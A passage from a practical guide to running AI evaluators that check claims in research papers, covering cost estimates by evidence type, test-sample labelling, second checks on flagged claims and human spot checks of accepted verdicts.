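2. **Remove the claims that need no judgment.** Match all references against bibliographic databases, and look for retractions and existing fact-checks. Set aside predictions whose outcome nobody has published.

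3. **Sort the rest by the evidence they need.** The table shows an invented batch. Its costs come from the token counts and prices in earlier sections, with Haiku 5.5 in the first four rows.

| Evidence needed | Claims | Starting set-up | Model and computing cost |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| A cited source | 600 | Relevant passages in the prompt, with reasoning | $0.26 |
| A data table or log | 150 | Database queries or a short program | $0.90 |
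| A derivation | 50 | Twelve different prompts, with long reasoning | $1.14 |
| The wider literature | 180 | Repeated search | $5.40 |
| A rerun of released code | 20 | An agent that runs the experiments | $88.00 |

The total is about $96, and reruns account for 92% of it, so they are best reserved for claims where an error would be expensive. Starting with a small model on derivations is reasonable because Naik and colleagues brought small models up to frontier level on some proofs by varying the prompts. The choice of model affects the total most in the literature group. Fable 5.2 would cost about $434 there, and if it were 5 points more accurate, it would be worth the extra money only when an error costs more than about $48. Time is a smaller concern. *RefVerifier*, the citation-checking tool for peer reviewers, took a median of 11 minutes for a manuscript with about 60 claims, mostly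 to fetch the cited papers. At that rate, 1,000 claims would take about three hours.

4. **Label a test sample.** Around 200 claims, with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong ones, are enough to reveal large differences. Most should come from the cited-source and literature groups, where the evaluator does most of its work. If there are too few wrong claims, plant some, including omissions such as a missing condition or sample size. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Keep another 50 claims for adjusting prompts and thresholds.

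5. **Start cheap and add one thing at a time.** Run the starting set-up on the sample, then try a better source, more reasoning or a larger model. Calculate the total cost with both error prices and the real share of wrong claims, and keep an addition only if it lowers that total. Checking each criterion separately is another option for small models, but Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, advise comparing a list of separate items with a single rubric before relying on it.

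6. **Give flagged claims a second check before a person sees them.** With 5% wrong claims and the error rates used above, the batch produces 140 flags. At five minutes each and $60 an hour, reviewing them costs $700, about seven times the model and computing bill. Sending them first to Fable 5.2 with reasoning costs about $5. If it clears half of the 95 false flags, it saves about four hours of review. If it also clears two of the 45 correct flags, the saving is worthwhile only when a false acceptance costs less than about $115.

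7. **Check some of the accepted claims.** A person should read about 100 of them, chosen at random. If none is wrong, the error rate among accepted claims is probably below 3%. If several are, return to the test sample before using the remaining verdicts.

8. **Keep the sample and the settings.** Record the model version, reasoning effort, token limit, prompt, search tools and date. Run the labelled sample again before the next batch, and whenever the provider changes the model or its prices.
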